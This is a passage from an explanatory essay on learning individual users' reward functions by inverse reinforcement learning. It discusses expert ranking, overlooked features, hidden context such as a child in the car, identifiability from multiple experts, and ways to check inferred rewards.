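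Castro and colleagues applied this to taxi drivers in Hangzhou, China, using ten drivers from each of three ranks. Drivers who spent less of the day without a passenger ranked higher. The learned reward gave high values to places such as bus stations, hospitals and the airport, even though the best drivers didn't go to the airport especially often. Nobody knows the true reward, so they could judge the result only by whether it seemed plausible. The paper dates from 2011, and Castro says in a preface that he wouldn't submit it for review in its current form.

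The ranking assumes that every driver is trying to keep the taxi full. A driver who would rather wait longer for a passenger than sit in city-centre traffic would rank as less expert. The method would learn to avoid that driver's choices, but a personalized system should learn from them.

### Overlooking something that matters

People may also neglect part of a task while demonstrating it. Someone who moves a robot arm to show it how to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the mug upright and forget to keep it away from a laptop. *Robots That Know What to Ask* models this by giving each feature its own rationality parameter:

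P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ_i β_i w_i φ_i(τ))

Here β_i measures how reliably the person attends to feature i, and φ_i(τ) is that feature's total over the demonstration τ. If β_i is close to zero, the demonstrations look the same whatever w_i is, so we can't tell whether the person is indifferent to the feature or forgot about it.

Comparing the directions of two users' weights is safe when a single β applies to all features, but not when each feature has its own. Suppose someone cares equally about speed and comfort, with weights of (0.5, 0.5), but attends to comfort only a ninth as reliably as to speed. If β is 1 for speed, the fitted weights are (0.5, 0.056), which point in the same direction as a hurried user's (0.9, 0.1). This person would make the same choices as a hurried user with β = 0.56, so more demonstrations of the same kind couldn't tell the two apart.

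The method looks for features that the person may have overlooked. If every demonstration keeps the mug upright but its distance from the laptop varies widely, distance is a likely candidate. To decide what counts as wide variation, the researchers simulate demonstrators who either pursue or ignore each feature. When the robot asks for more demonstrations, it names the feature that may have been overlooked.

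Before this, the method has to decide which features to ask about. In the tests with irrelevant objects on the table, a language model decided by judging whether "a typical human" would consider each feature necessary. This avoids pointless questions about distance from a fork. But it also assumes an average user again, so the robot would never ask about something that matters only to the person it is learning from.

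### A child in the back seat

Behaviour can also differ because of something the system doesn't record. Suppose two parents both value each minute saved at +1 and each hard braking at −1 when alone or −4 with a child in the car. The fast trip from the first section, which saves ten minutes with four hard brakings, is worth 6 to either parent when alone and −6 with the child. The smooth trip is worth 0 either way.

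One parent has the child in the car on 80% of recorded trips and the other on 10%. With β = 1, the first parent takes the fast trip 20% of the time and the second 90%. If we fit one braking penalty to each parent without knowing about the child, we get 2.8 for the first and 2.0 for the second. The parents seem to have different priorities, and neither penalty is right for any trip. The system would choose the smooth trip when the first parent drives alone and the fast trip when the second parent has the child, each with an expected value difference (EVD) of 6.

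More data wouldn't help unless they recorded whether the child was present or something that predicts it, such as the time of the school run. A model with switching rewards might find both penalties, but predicting the next trip would still require information about which one applies.

Some circumstances affect everyone. If nobody turns left at a junction because it is illegal, a method that doesn't know the rule might infer that people dislike turning left. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) separates such rules from personal preferences. It groups unlabelled demonstrations and learns one set of constraints for everybody and separate reward weights for each group. Unlike the methods that attribute every difference to skill, it doesn't assume a common reward. But a restriction that applies to only one person, such as a bridge too low for their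 van, could still look like a preference, because the method learns only shared constraints.

### Learning one reward from several experts

Observing people in different conditions can remove some of the ambiguity in IRL. Suppose Alice takes the motorway 73% of the time and a back road the rest of the time. With β = 1, this means she prefers the motorway by one unit of reward. She may like motorways, or she may like the café where this one ends. Suppose a diversion then takes both roads to the same village. She will still take the motorway 73% of the time if she likes motorways, but only 50% of the time if she liked the café.

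Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out when this kind of comparison determines the whole reward. They start from the shaping ambiguity, which means that a policy π is optimal, under the usual model of noisy choice, for any reward of the form

r(s,a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) v(s')

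where T gives the transition probabilities and v can be any function of the state. With |S| states, one expert's policy therefore leaves |S| numbers undetermined.

Suppose another expert has the same reward but faces different transition probabilities or has a different discount factor. We can write the same expression for that expert, with another unknown function in place of v. Since the reward is the same, the two expressions must be equal for every state and action. With |A| actions, this gives |A| × |S| linear equations in 2|S| unknowns. By the theorem, the reward is determined up to an added constant exactly when the matrix of these equations has rank 2|S| − 1. The constant doesn't matter because adding it to every reward doesn't change anyone's choices.

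A grid with 100 states and four actions gives 400 equations in 200 unknowns, so the rank has to be 199. Rolland and colleagues compared two experts in such a grid, one whose moves went astray 40% of the time and one whose moves did so 20% of the time. The rank condition held, and they recovered the reward up to a constant. Giving the experts different discount factors in the same grid also worked.

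Knowing which features the reward depends on can make it easier to identify. In a 400-state model of a firm deciding how much to invest, the rank was 552, below the 799 needed to determine the reward. But once the researchers assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features, two experts were enough to determine the weights exactly.

The theorem doesn't directly apply to experts with different rewards. Suppose we observe Alice only before the diversion, when she takes the motorway 73% of the time, and Bob only after it, when he takes it 50% of the time. If they have the same reward, Alice must have liked the café. But if their rewards can differ, perhaps Alice likes motorways and Bob doesn't care. We can then no longer set the two expressions equal, so each person's reward is as ambiguous as before.

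The equations can still reveal some disagreements. In the 100-state grid, most pairs of different rewards would produce behaviour that no common reward could explain, so the equations would have no solution. But as Alice and Bob show, a common reward can sometimes explain two people who want different things. The equations may also fail for other reasons, for example because the two people have different values of β, which the theorem assumes are the same. With policies estimated from real data, the equations would never hold exactly.

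Observing the same person in several conditions is more promising for personalization. Rolland and colleagues note that their results also apply to one expert in an environment that changes over time, as long as the reward stays fixed and the expert adapts to each change. If we have Alice's trips from before and after the diversion, we can learn about her reward without assuming anything about Bob's.

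Even so, no number of experts is enough to determine the full reward if the state includes something that changes on its own, such as the weather. Alice may hate rain, but if none of her actions can stop it, how much she hates it can't be inferred from her choices. This ambiguity is fairly harmless, since her route can't stop the rain either. The missing child is a more serious problem because the system doesn't record that circumstance at all.

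### Checking without knowing the true reward

For real people, we can't compute EVD or compare the inferred weights with the true ones, but we can still run checks that help rule out some of the other explanations.

One test is to predict what a user will do in a new environment. For example, if a reward fitted to the novice's scrapes predicts that the novice won't wait for the gap to widen, we can check whether the novice waits. The personalized reward should predict this behavior better than both the pooled reward and a model that only copies the user's old habits. Yu and colleagues' maze test with a moved barrier had this design, but its users were simulated. Ziebart and colleagues' test with real drivers used new trips but the same road network.

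Rolland and colleagues also show when this kind of prediction should work. Every reward that fits the old environments leads to optimal behaviour in the new one exactly when we would learn nothing more about the reward from watching an expert there. In a windy grid, they found that observing four experts under different winds was enough to plan for other winds, although it did not fully determine the reward. If this condition holds and we have plenty of data, a failed prediction suggests that one of our assumptions about the user is wrong. If it doesn't hold, the prediction may have failed because the old data wasn't informative enough.

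However, a successful prediction doesn't prove that we have found what someone wants. A person who likes comfort but always forgets about it when choosing will probably forget about it in the new environment too. The system would predict this person's choices well and then plan uncomfortable trips for them.

Another check is to shuffle the user labels, refit the personalized model and see whether its predictions get worse. If they don't, the personal weights were only fitting noise. Suppose Alice took route A on all three of her trips and Bob took route B on all three of his. There are 20 ways to divide the six trips evenly between them, and two of these separate the routes completely, so chance would produce this split 10% of the time. With four trips each, the figure is about 3%.

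Shuffling trips between drivers shows whether it matters who made each trip, but not why. A lasting difference in skill would give the same result as a difference in objectives. We can rule out some circumstances by swapping trips only between people who drove at the same time of day on the same roads.

As a comparison, participants in Chen and colleagues' table-tennis trial also rated the mixture of strokes furthest from their own. A stroke fitted to another, randomly chosen participant would have been a harder test, because the furthest mixture was bound to look wrong. In a similar check, Eldagla and colleagues removed users' personal weights and found almost no change in accuracy.

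We can also check whether a user's weights are stable over time. If Alice's weights change between March and June, we should compare that change with the difference between her weights on odd and even days in March, which shows how much her estimates vary by chance. A larger change between months could mean that she has become more skilled, that her circumstances have changed or that she wants something different. If her weights are stable, they are less likely to reflect a passing mood, but they could still reflect a permanent lack of skill or a lasting circumstance, such as always having a child in the car.

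Kirk and colleagues' follow-up with the PRISM participants two years later was partly a test of this kind. Personalization helped little, but the study can't show whether this was because people's preferences had changed or because personalization had been weak from the start. The researchers also asked participants to repeat some judgements, which shows how consistent people's answers are.

Finally, asking users is the most direct way to find out whether they are indifferent to a feature or have overlooked it. In the user study in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, 12 people taught a real robot arm to carry a mug. The robot asked for more demonstrations in three ways: without guidance, after showing the path it would currently take, or after naming the feature it was unsure about. Naming the feature improved the learned reward's score by an average of 0.021, while the other two lowered it by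 0.018 and 0.016.

Most of this advantage came from how the researchers used the demonstrations. When the robot had named a feature, they assumed that the person had attended to it and weighted the demonstration accordingly. Without this weighting, the score fell by 0.017 even when the robot had named the feature. With the same weighting in all three conditions, the differences were not statistically significant. But the robot's explanation justifies the weighting, because participants who heard it overwhelmingly reported concentrating on the right feature, whereas those who only watched the robot often misidentified the problem.

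The study didn't test whether asking people can separate indifference from inattention, because the researchers told everyone in advance to care about all four features. The robot also always named the correct feature. For real use, the paper suggests asking whether a feature matters to the person before requesting demonstrations.

People's answers can be misleading too. The traveller in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' example says she wants the shortest flight but usually buys the cheapest. It may help to ask about something more concrete than weights. In the robot study, five participants preferred to hear which feature the robot was unsure about, but five preferred to see its planned path, often because this gave them a specific movement to correct. A car could show Alice the trip it would choose and ask what she would change.
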